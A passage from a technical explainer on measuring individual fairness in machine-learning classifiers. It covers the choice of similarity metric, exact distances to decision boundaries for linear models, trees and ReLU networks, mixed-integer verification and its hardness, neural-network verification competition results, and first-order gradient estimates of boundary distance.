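Changing the metric's weights can't change the order of applicants by distance under a linear rule such as the bank's, because each applicant's distance is the size of their score divided by a number that is the same for everyone. If the metric gave savings half weight, every distance would shrink by a factor of about 1.71. Ana and Ben would both be about 0.12 from the line instead of 0.2, so they would fail at a fixed radius of 0.15 instead of passing. Under the lender's two-part rule, or a deep network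 with a curved boundary, different people are close to different parts of the boundary, so new weights can change their distances by different factors and reverse their order.

The choice of similarity metric affects measured individual fairness more in some tasks than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compared several metrics on the decisions of reinforcement learning agents. The choice of metric had little effect in a hiring task. It had a larger effect in fraud detection, where the Bray–Curtis distance gave a different result from the other metrics.

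### Standardised and weighted distances

The simplest choice is Euclidean distance on standardised features, computed after subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This requires no expert judgement, and the distance doesn't depend on whether income is recorded in dollars or thousands of dollars.

But the weights then depend on which applicants are in the data, and the spread of their debts and incomes doesn't show how much weight the lender should give debt. If debts vary twice as widely as incomes, standardising gives a unit of debt half the weight of a unit of income, and Q is closer to the boundary than P. If the two vary equally, the weights are equal and P is closer.

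Euclidean distance also counts the same difference twice when two features overlap, such as salary and total income. The Mahalanobis distance can correct for this:

d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y))

K is a matrix of weights, chosen so that the quantity under the root is never negative. If K is diagonal, each feature has its own weight, and giving debt half weight means setting its entry to 1/4. Off-diagonal entries allow for combinations of features. K is traditionally the inverse of the covariance matrix, which removes the correlations between features. This choice still only describes how people vary, so the designer must decide separately which differences should matter. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* notes that this generally requires deep knowledge of the field.

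Distances also grow with the number of features. Two randomly chosen people are typically about 2 apart on two uncorrelated standardised features, and about 14 apart on a hundred. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, argues that a large enough feature space lets a decision-maker treat each individual at will. The Lipschitz condition does not constrain pairs more than 1 apart, so a metric that puts everyone far apart permits almost any treatment.

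### Features that cost nothing to change

Giving sensitive features zero weight in the metric, as Yadav and colleagues do, reflects the view that a difference in race or sex never justifies different treatment. If the classifier uses a feature the metric ignores, distances to the boundary can shrink to zero. For example, if the bank's metric ignored savings, every applicant would be at distance zero, because a change in savings alone could take any of them to the boundary.

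Because other features can reveal a person's race or sex, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, look for all the directions in the data along which sensitive differences run. They start with groups of comparable cases, which differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task. They model the features of each case as

φ = A·u + B·v + noise

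where u stands for the sensitive attributes and v for the relevant ones. Within a comparable group v hardly changes, so most of the variation comes from A·u. Their method, FACE, estimates the directions of this variation and gives them zero weight.

FACE works on the features that a neural network has learned, not on the raw inputs. Networks often turn curved patterns in raw data into roughly straight ones, so a few directions can capture a sensitive attribute. In one test, Mukherjee and colleagues treated 1,200 popular baby names as comparable words. When the metric ignored 50 directions, five of seven racial, gender and age associations in a set of word vectors were no longer statistically significant. Harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, remained, but so did the association of mathematics with male terms.

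FACE depends on the members of each group being comparable. If they also differ in relevant ways, the learned metric may ignore those differences too. Mukherjee and colleagues prove an error bound, part of which comes from this problem and does not shrink with more data.

Giving a sensitive feature zero weight is a moral choice. Fleisher, in *What's fair about individual fairness*, describes a university that considers a Black applicant with an SAT score of 1250 similar to a white applicant with 1400, because Black applicants typically have less access to test preparation and the test may be biased. A metric that gives race zero weight cannot include this adjustment.

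In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment to determine whether race, sex and age should count when courts assess the risk of reoffending. They showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal records. One defendant in each pair was labelled low-risk and the other high-risk, and participants judged whether the difference was fair. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

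Participants judged it fair to give similar defendants opposite labels in 54% of cases when they saw only the records, 56% when they also saw race, 54% with sex and 58% with age. The differences between these percentages were not statistically significant. Even without demographic information, participants accepted the opposite labels more than half the time, which casts doubt on the measure of similarity or on how widely people share the principle that similar individuals should be treated similarly.

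The researchers concluded that age and sex should count in the similarity metric and race should not, but they relied largely on legal and policy arguments. American courts examine racial classifications most strictly and age classifications least strictly. If race counted, the distance between two defendants who differed only in race would no longer be zero, and a fairness check might overlook their opposite labels.

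### Categories, fixed traits and images

Marital status is a categorical feature, so programmers usually encode it as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the person's category. This puts any two categories the same distance apart. Numbering them 1, 2 and 3 would arbitrarily put the first twice as far from the third as from the second.

Standardising 0/1 category columns can isolate small groups. If half the population belongs to a category, its column has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the difference between a member and a non-member becomes 2. If only 1% belong, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference becomes about 10. A test with a radius of 1 would never compare members of that minority with anyone outside it.

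Categorical features also leave gaps between possible people, so the nearest boundary point may describe someone who is half married, much like the impossible person in Ranzato and colleagues' example. The distance to that point can be smaller than the distance to the nearest possible person with a different decision. Trying each real category in turn, as Yadav and colleagues do with sensitive features, avoids this problem.

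Some features, such as age and race, are immutable, meaning that people cannot choose to change them. Recourse, the change a rejected person would have to make to be accepted, therefore cannot involve changing these features. A fairness test can still vary them, because it compares the person with someone else. So the same classifier may need one metric for fairness and another for recourse.

Distance between inputs need not measure similarity between people, and this is clearest with images. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, give the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays, where the metric should compare the features that relate to pneumonia. Pixel distance doesn't do this. Suppose an X-ray has a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.05 moves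 the image a Euclidean distance of 50, although the patient's lungs are the same. Changing the brightness of a patch of 50 by 50 pixels by 0.5, which could be the difference between a healthy lung and a diseased one, moves it only 25.

Images within a small pixel distance of a photograph are mostly slightly altered copies of it, not pictures of similar people. The distance to the decision boundary in pixels therefore measures how much the image must change before the decision changes, but not whether the classifier treats similar people alike.

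### Learning the metric from human judgements

People who can't write down a metric may still recognise similar cases. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed approximating the metric from the answers of a human arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter mostly answers questions such as "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which is often easier than giving a numerical similarity. The method still needs a few numerical answers, and it assumes the arbiter makes no mistakes in the comparisons.

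For *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked twenty Americans who had served on juries to estimate how likely each of 200 Florida defendants was to reoffend. The researchers treated defendants with similar ratings as similar and fitted several Mahalanobis metrics. These reproduced relative comparisons much better than Euclidean distance or the inverse covariance metric, but were only slightly better at predicting the ratings themselves.

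The jurors disagreed widely about whether to grant bail at the same perceived risk. On average, they would have granted it to 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but the rate for individual jurors ranged from 0% to 76.5%. It is unclear whose judgement a shared metric should represent.

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer EXPLORE, a method for learning from pairs. It assumes that a judge calls two cases comparable with probability 2 / (1 + e^(d²)), where d is the distance between them. This probability is 1 when d is zero and falls as d grows. The method then finds the K that makes the judges' answers most likely.

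Their main test of EXPLORE on data about people took its labels from census records of 48,842 people instead of from human judges. They labeled two people comparable if they were of opposite sex and in the same income bracket, above or below $50,000, and not comparable if they were in different brackets. A classifier trained with the resulting metric, and without using gender, gave the same prediction for 99.3% of people when the researchers changed race and gender, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary classifier. Balanced accuracy, which gives both income brackets equal weight, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. But the labels can build past unfairness into the metric. If a woman earned $45,000 for work that paid a man $55,000, the two would be labeled not comparable.

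Olson and colleagues use only comparisons between people and allow for mistakes. They assume a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, in which an expert considers i more similar to j than to k with probability

1 / (1 + e^(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)))

If the squared distances are 1 and 3, the expert chooses the closer person 88% of the time. If they are equal, the expert is equally likely to choose either person. The consistency of the answers therefore determines the scale of the metric. Less consistent experts would make all the distances shorter, so more people would fail the test at a fixed radius.

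The algorithm looks for the Mahalanobis matrix K that best fits the answers. It uses gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps but can arrive at a poor K if it starts from a poor estimate. The algorithm therefore first estimates the distances between people from the comparisons and derives a rough K from them as a starting point. Olson and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of people compared.

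They tested the method on synthetic data and on real records about employment, credit card defaults, diabetes and other subjects, but simulated all the experts' answers. For each dataset, they drew a random "true" metric, used it to generate answers for about half of all possible triples, and checked whether the algorithm recovered it. The estimates converged quickly, but for 120 people, half of all triples is about 840,000 answers. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' jurors needed 71 minutes on average to rate 200 defendants.

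Olson and colleagues then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and measured the networks' fairness under both metrics. One measure was the average factor by which a model's error grows when a person's features change slightly in an unfavourable way, so a value near 1 indicates fairness. On the five datasets in the main results, the values under the two metrics differed by less than 1%.

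The estimated and true metrics agreed much less well on the worst pairs. On the credit card data, the largest ratio of output difference to distance was 2.47 under the estimated metric and 0.95 under the true one. On one synthetic dataset, the estimated metric made the model look fairer than it was, with a ratio of 13.6 compared with 26.1 under the true metric. Olson and colleagues point out that a maximum is volatile and small errors in short distances can change it greatly. But the Lipschitz condition applies to every pair, and a boundary distance depends on the single nearest boundary point, so agreement on average does not guarantee that either measurement is accurate.

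The simulated metrics also depended on only 3 directions in a space of 20 features, so differences along the other 17 did not affect the distance. A classifier that responds to any of those 17 can give different decisions to people at distance zero from each other. The features were mixtures of the original ones, so a small change in this space might not describe a person who could exist.

Asking fewer questions saves money but means more of the metric has to be guessed. In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) start with known similarities between a few people in a network and train a model to predict which others are similar. Dwork and colleagues suggested using machine learning to build the metric within a group and keeping human judgement for comparisons between groups, which are the most exposed to prejudice.

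Averaging many judgements reduces random error, but Fleisher stresses that people also have systematic biases, often without knowing it, and that averaging does not remove a bias that most judges share. The Bradley–Terry model treats mistakes as random, so if all the experts judged minority applicants by the same stereotype, the algorithm would learn that stereotype as part of the metric. Fleisher recommends checking the results with group fairness measures, which can reveal a pattern that no single comparison shows.

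### The moral question inside the metric

In *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017) object that individual fairness moves the responsibility for fairness from the predictor to the distance metric. If the metric uses protected attributes, directly or indirectly, a classifier can satisfy the definition and still discriminate.

Fleisher describes two universities that both want to admit students who will succeed. One learns from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other gives Black applicants extra points to offset unequal access to preparation. Each university's decisions are individually fair under some metric. Choosing between the metrics requires a prior view of which uses of race are fair, so Fleisher concludes that individual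 fairness cannot be the definition of fairness.

Fleisher also doubts that a suitable metric always exists. In one example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, but the committee is still undecided. If indecision means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, then Claire was as far from the ideal as Bridget before the retake and still is after it. But Claire's application has improved, so she must now be closer to the ideal, which is a contradiction.

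This argument assumes that distance from an ideal measures merit, but a similarity metric need not measure merit. Dwork and colleagues note that a one-dimensional credit score is naturally read as a measure of quality, but that this reading is no longer clear when a metric covers several attributes. The committee's indecision therefore need not mean that the distances are equal. A metric for admissions must still assign a number to the difference between charity work and a science prize, and reasonable people may reject any such number.

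Dwork and colleagues answer the broader criticism by arguing that institutions already use metrics, openly or not. Lenders rely on credit scores, colleges combine grades with test results, and some admissions offices add points for disadvantaged students. Dwork and colleagues want these metrics to be public and open to continual revision. Where the true similarities are unknown, they would accept the best approximation society can agree on. Fleisher allows that a metric can usefully collect moral judgements people have already made, and that people can then use the Lipschitz condition to find decisions that conflict with those judgements.

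Disclosing the metric does not make it correct, but it gives people something specific to dispute. If the lender published its weights, Q could argue that debt should count for more or less. Regulators have not yet required such disclosures. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no American statute or regulation has put the technical criterion of individual fairness into practice.

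## Exact distances and why deep networks resist them

Given a metric, each person has a definite distance to the decision boundary, but only a few kinds of classifier have a formula for it. Linear classifiers have one, and computing the distance takes only a little more work for single decision trees and for classifiers with several linear scores. A deep network's boundary consists of a vast number of flat pieces, and the time to find the nearest one can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

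### Linear rules

Take a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the features. Changing the features by δ changes the score by w·δ, and to reach the boundary this change must equal the size of the score. In Euclidean distance, a step of a given length changes the score most if it points along w. It then changes the score by its own length times ‖w‖₂, the length of w. The shortest step to the boundary therefore has length

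|w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂

For Ana, this gives |−0.2| / 1 = 0.2, as before. The nearest boundary point is (4.12, 3.16), which describes an applicant with $1,200 more income and $1,600 more savings than Ana.

For other norms, the distance formula divides by the dual norm of w instead of its length. The dual norm is the most that a step of length one can add to the score. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L∞ are duals of each other. Ana's L1 distance is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, because the shortest path to the boundary changes only savings, the feature with the larger weight. Her L∞ distance is 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.8), about 0.14, because L∞ measures only the largest change, so both features can rise by that amount.

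These differences grow with the number of features. Suppose a rule has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.1, and an applicant's score is −0.2. The distance is 0.2 in L2, 2 in L1 and 0.02 in L∞. At a similarity radius of 0.1, the applicant passes under L2 and L1 but fails under L∞.

Under the matrix metric from the previous section, √((x − y)ᵀ K (x − y)), the distance is

|w·x + b| / √(wᵀK⁻¹w)

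If savings have half weight, K has diagonal entries 1 and 1/4, and its inverse has diagonal entries 1 and 4. The denominator is then √(0.36 + 4 × 0.64), or about 1.71, the factor by which all the distances shrank in that section's example. The nearest boundary point also lies in a different direction, and now describes someone with about $400 more income and $2,200 more savings than Ana.

If the classifier uses a feature that the metric ignores, the distance falls to zero. As the feature's weight in the metric shrinks to zero, its entry in K⁻¹ grows without limit, and so does the denominator. Suppose the metric ignores age, but the bank adds 0.01 to an applicant's score for every year of age above 40 and subtracts 0.01 for every year below. If Ana is 40, an otherwise identical 60-year-old scores exactly zero and gets the loan, so Ana's distance is zero.

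The formula also gives a distance of zero to a 40-year-old with a score of −2, who would have to be 240 to reach the boundary. If age is limited to between 18 and 90, it can add at most 0.5 to this applicant's score. Income and savings must add the other 1.5, so the distance is 1.5.

In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) impose such limits by giving every feature a fixed range. They call two people similar if each feature differs by no more than its own threshold. A sensitive feature can have an infinite threshold, so it may take any value in its range. Their method checks whether any similar pair within these ranges receives different decisions. For linear classifiers it can do this exactly, but whole-number features can make the running time grow exponentially in the worst case.

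### Several classes and decision trees

Some classifiers compute a linear score for each of several classes and pick the highest. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, give each pair of classes its own boundary, where their two scores tie. The difference between two linear scores is itself linear, so the formula applies to each pair. For a person in class i, the boundary distance is the smallest value of

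(fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

over all other classes j, again with the dual norm in the denominator.

The nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest score. Suppose a bank can accept an applicant, refer the case to a loan officer or reject it. One applicant's acceptance score is 1 higher than the referral score and 1.2 higher than the rejection score. If the respective differences in weights have lengths 2 and 4, the boundary with referral is 1/2 = 0.5 away and the boundary with rejection is 1.2/4 = 0.3 away.

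Taking the smallest distance works for a person inside a convex region with flat sides, because they would reach the nearest side first. It fails for someone outside the region who has to get in. The lender in the previous section accepts applicants with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10. An applicant with an income of 37 and a debt of 14 misses the limits by 3 and 4 and must meet both, so the Euclidean distance is 5 rather than 3.

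The lender's rule is a small decision tree. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is at least 40, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf with a label. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each feature. A person's distance from a box is the chosen norm of the amounts by which their features fall outside its limits, with features within the limits counted as zero. The boundary distance is the smallest distance to any box with a different label. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and 50 features, computing it takes at most 50,000 simple comparisons per person.

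Many lenders use forests, in which hundreds of trees vote, and exact distances are much harder to compute for these. Each combination of one leaf from every tree can define its own box. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, although most are empty. John and colleagues list such ensembles, along with neural networks, among the models for which exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

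### The boundary of a deep network

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). The neuron is "on" if z is positive and "off" otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between on and off, the network is a linear function of its inputs and the formula for linear rules applies. But moving from an input to the boundary may switch some neurons.

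Suppose the bank adds one neuron that gives extra credit for savings above 3.1:

0.6·income + 0.8·savings − 5 + max(0, savings − 3.1)

Ana has savings of 3, so the neuron is off and her score is still −0.2. The formula still puts the boundary 0.2 away, at (4.12, 3.16). But the neuron is on at that point, so the weights there are 0.6 and 1.8. The boundary in that region is the line 0.6·income + 1.8·savings = 8.1, and the point on it nearest to Ana is (4.05, 3.15), only 0.16 away.

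One neuron creates two regions to check. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns, each with its own linear function and possibly its own piece of the boundary. How many patterns occur depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, a layer of 10 neurons divides the plane along 10 lines into at most 56 regions, rather than 1,024. With five inputs, a layer of 300 neurons can create about 20 billion regions. With 300 or more inputs, the same layer can produce all 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

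A deep network's decision boundary usually curves towards the accepted region in some places and towards the rejected region in others, so neither region is convex. A search that moves along the boundary to get closer to a person can therefore stop at a point that is closer than those around it, even though a closer one exists elsewhere on the boundary. Jiang and colleagues call the exact distance intractable for deep networks and use a gradient-based approximation, which the next section describes.

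### The exact search as a mixed-integer program

An exact search can still avoid checking every region. The standard approach writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each neuron, let z be its weighted sum, a its output and t a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Let C be a constant larger than the size of any value that z can take. The constraints are:

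- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ C·t
- a ≤ z + C·(1 − t)

If t is 1, the first and third lines force a to equal z. If t is 0, the second line forces a to be zero, and the first then requires z to be zero or less. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives an equivalent version with two on-off variables per neuron.

The program minimises the distance between the person x and a new input x′, subject to these constraints for every neuron and the constraint that some other class scores at least as high at x′ as the person's own class. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) points out that the L1, L2 and L∞ norms need no additional integer variables. The matrix metric doesn't either, since its square is a convex quadratic function. Categorical features need one 0-1 variable per category, with exactly one equal to 1, which also rules out fractional category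 values such as the half-married applicant in the previous section.

Solvers use branch and bound. They first let every t take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the true distance. They then pick a neuron, split the problem into one case with t = 0 and another with t = 1, and repeat. Whenever a case's lower bound exceeds the distance to a boundary point they have already found, they drop that case and everything under it. They don't need to split on neurons that cannot switch anywhere near the person, because their t is known in advance. In the worst case, they can't drop any cases and work through all 2ⁿ.

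Many programs instead check whether any input within distance r receives a different decision. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that repeating this check, halving the range of possible values for r each time, finds the distance. Ten checks narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. A fairness test at a fixed similarity radius needs only one check.

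Finding the distance itself tends to be harder. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) computed L1 distances for handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. These problems were much harder than a related task with a limited input region, and only the smaller networks were manageable with every method tested.

Exact distances can show whether a change to a model really moved the boundary. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used verification to examine a training method meant to make networks resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The method had made small MNIST networks more robust to any such change, including changes that no existing search had found.

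*Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) computed exact L∞ distances for 100 images per dataset. For a clothing-image classifier with two layers of 40 neurons, cutting the inputs from 784 pixels to 50 raised the average distance by almost 90% and lowered accuracy by less than 10%. Part of this increase may come from the norm, because L∞ allows every input to change at once, so fewer inputs leave fewer ways to change the network's score.

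### What the hardness theorems say

Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A proposed input is quick to check, but an algorithm that always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such an algorithm would also yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

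The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a neuron computes 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the number of true terms in the clause. The result is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it isn't. The network adds these results, and the sum can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for checking networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

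Real inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the proof needs an extra piece of network to rule these out. The piece that Katz and colleagues describe still allows values such as 0.5. Requiring x − max(0, 2x − 1) to be zero fixes this, because the expression is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1 and so is zero only at those two values.

Weng and colleagues proved that even approximating the distance is hard in the worst case. If an algorithm returns a radius r within which the decision provably cannot change, and the true distance is r₀, the approximation ratio is r₀/r. They showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1))·ln n for the L1 distance in ReLU networks with n neurons. Here o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows, and ln n is the natural logarithm of n, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 neurons.

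This proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. Each set becomes a network input that starts at 0, and raising the input close to 1 selects the set. The network's output becomes positive only when the selected sets cover every item. The L1 distance from the starting point to the boundary is therefore almost exactly the number of sets in the smallest cover, which is known to be hard to approximate. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time, Weng and colleagues also rule out any algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(n^c), for some fixed c.

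Other models can be as difficult to check as ReLU networks. John and colleagues show that deciding whether a model treats any two similar individuals differently is NP-hard, even when its score is a polynomial of degree two.

All these theorems concern the worst case, and their networks are built to encode puzzles rather than trained on data. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that NP-hard problems may still be solvable in practice. They report that better algorithms and hardware have made leading mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

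### What exact solvers could do in 2026

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-warning system for drones. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. These networks are still a standard test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs completed all 186 checks on them within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The winner, α,β-CROWN, often took about two seconds.

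The competition's main track had 3,373 questions, most of them about whether a network's output could break a stated requirement within a given input region. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164, or 94%. It combines branch and bound with fast calculations of bounds on each neuron's value and, for smaller networks, mixed-integer programming. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

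| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per question | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| MalBeWare, malware detection | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 100 s | 150 of 150 |
| CORA, small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
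| CIFAR-100, small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| ViT, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, large images | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone does not determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN answered every question about the largest network in the table, but some of those questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It had more trouble with the far smaller vision transformers, which contain nonlinear operations other than ReLUs. The CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude images that a simple method could already verify, so the success rates there understate what the solver could do on a random sample.

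For another benchmark, Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on a fuller sample of 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish on 5% of the 60,000 image-network pairs, and on 14% of those for the hardest network. These networks had been trained to make such proofs possible, so ordinary networks of the same size could well be harder to verify.

One benchmark, SAT ReLU, consists of 3-SAT puzzles turned into networks, much as in the proof by Katz and colleagues. Four programs solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The theorem concerns how the time grows as puzzles get larger, so this result doesn't contradict it.

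An exact method can still give a wrong answer if its software has a bug. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. On the ViT benchmark, the program ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. A false proof on ViT could easily go unnoticed, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images with known counterexamples. Close to the boundary, rounding can also change which score is higher from one computer to another, so the organisers did not penalise counterexamples whose outputs missed the requirement by up to 0.0001.

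Networks that score loan or job applicants often have tens or hundreds of inputs, so they are closer to the collision and sentence benchmarks than to the image benchmarks. An exact fairness test at one radius is therefore realistic for many of them, including with verifiers designed for fairness metrics. Measuring everyone's distance takes much longer. With ten yes-or-no questions for each of 10,000 applicants, a solver would take a little over two days at two seconds per question and almost four months at 100 seconds per question.

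## Estimates from scores, gradients and local models

Exact solvers can take months to compute how far thousands of people are from a large network's decision boundary. Researchers therefore often estimate these distances using the network's scores and their gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each feature changes. Computing both takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The estimate is exact for linear classifiers and usually good close to the boundary, but farther away it can be several times too high or too low.

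### The first-order estimate

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, start from the exact definition. The distance from x to the boundary between classes i and j is the length of the shortest change δ that makes their scores tie:

fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ)

For a deep network this equation is too hard to solve, so they replace each score with a straight-line approximation at x:

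fᵢ(x + δ) ≈ fᵢ(x) + ∇fᵢ(x)·δ

Here ∇fᵢ(x) is the gradient of the score. The tie is now a linear equation in δ, so the distance formula for linear rules applies, with the difference between the gradients in place of the weights:

|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

The denominator again uses the dual norm. For two classes with logit gap z, the estimate is |z| / ‖∇z‖, and under a matrix metric K the denominator becomes √(∇zᵀK⁻¹∇z). The bank's original rule has gradient (0.6, 0.8) everywhere, so the estimate of 0.2 for Ana is exact.

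*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the same formula starting from the boundary. It measures the person's distance to a plane tangent to the boundary. The point of tangency isn't known in advance, so the formula uses the gradient at the person's position in place of the gradient at that point. This works if the two gradients are nearly the same.

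With more than two classes, the estimated distance to the boundary is the smallest of the pairwise estimates, as it is for linear scores. To save time on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Elsayed and colleagues compared the correct class only with the highest-scoring alternative. This can miss a closer boundary with another class, as in the example of the bank that can refer applicants to a loan officer.

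### Why the estimate errs in both directions

A classifier with a single input x and the logit gap g(x) = x² − 1 accepts anyone with x above 1 or below −1, so its boundary consists of the points 1 and −1. The slope of g at x is 2x.

At x = 3 the gap is 8 and the slope is 6, so the estimate is 8/6 ≈ 1.33. The true distance is 2. The estimate is too low because the slope falls from 6 to 2 on the way to the boundary.

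At x = 0.1 the gap is −0.99 and the slope is 0.2, so the estimated distance is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95. The true distance is 0.9. The estimate is too large because the slope rises from 0.2 to 2 on the way to the boundary.

These errors make the person at 0.1, who is closer to the boundary, appear almost four times as far away as the person at 3. At a similarity radius of 1.5, the test would wrongly fail the person at 3 and pass the person at 0.1.

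At x = 0 the slope is zero and the estimate is infinite. Elsayed and colleagues add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁶, to the denominator to prevent division by zero, but this gives an estimate of a million for someone whose true distance is 1.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives an exact expression for the distance in a chosen direction that makes the source of the error visible. Let s be the rate at which the gap closes at the start, and let R be the part of the change in the gap that the straight-line approximation misses. The distance t to the boundary in that direction is then

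t = (|z| + R) / s

From x = 3, R is 4 and the distance is (8 + 4)/6 = 2. From x = 0.1, the gap closes faster than predicted, so R is negative (−0.81), and the distance is (0.99 − 0.81)/0.2 = 0.9. The first-order estimate leaves R out. Calculating R requires knowing t, but a known limit on the size of R would turn the estimate into a bound.

For a smooth score, R shrinks with the square of the distance, so the estimate improves as a person gets closer to the boundary, provided the slope there isn't zero. The estimate is 4.5% too low at x = 1.1 (0.095 instead of 0.1) and 0.5% too low at x = 1.01.

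In a ReLU network the slope changes abruptly whenever a neuron switches on or off. This is why Ana's estimated distance is still 0.2 under the rule with extra credit for savings, although her true distance is about 0.16.

For a one-hot category such as marital status, the gradient may also say little about the effect of an actual change of category.

### Linearising logits or probabilities

A network's logits and softmax probabilities give the same decision boundary, because the probabilities of two classes are equal exactly where their logits are equal, but they give different first-order estimates of the distance to it. Jiang and colleagues used logits in the formula. Sharma and Paydarfar (2020) used softmax probabilities in *FaiR-N*, a method for training networks to give different groups similar average distances to the boundary.

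Let p be the probability of acceptance in a two-class network. The difference between the two probabilities is 2p − 1, and its gradient is 2p(1 − p)∇z. Substituting p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) and simplifying gives an estimated distance of

sinh(|z|) / ‖∇z‖

where sinh(z) is (e^z − e^(−z))/2. Sharma and Paydarfar derive an equivalent expression. Linearising the logits gives |z| / ‖∇z‖.

The two estimates nearly agree for small gaps, because sinh(z) is then close to z (sinh(0.2) is 0.201). They diverge quickly as the gap grows. For an applicant with a score of 4 and a gradient of length one under the bank's original rule, the estimate from the logits is 4, which is correct, and the estimate from the probabilities is 27.3.

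The error arises because the probability curve flattens as it approaches 1. This applicant's acceptance probability is 0.982, and a small change in the score hardly affects it. A straight line with that gentle slope reaches one half much farther away than the actual curve does, because the curve soon steepens.

Logits are better than probabilities for estimating distance to the decision boundary. For a linear rule, logits give the exact distance, while probabilities overestimate it by more the farther a point is from the boundary. For a curved score, neither is reliable, although the overestimate from the probabilities could in principle offset an underestimate from the logits.

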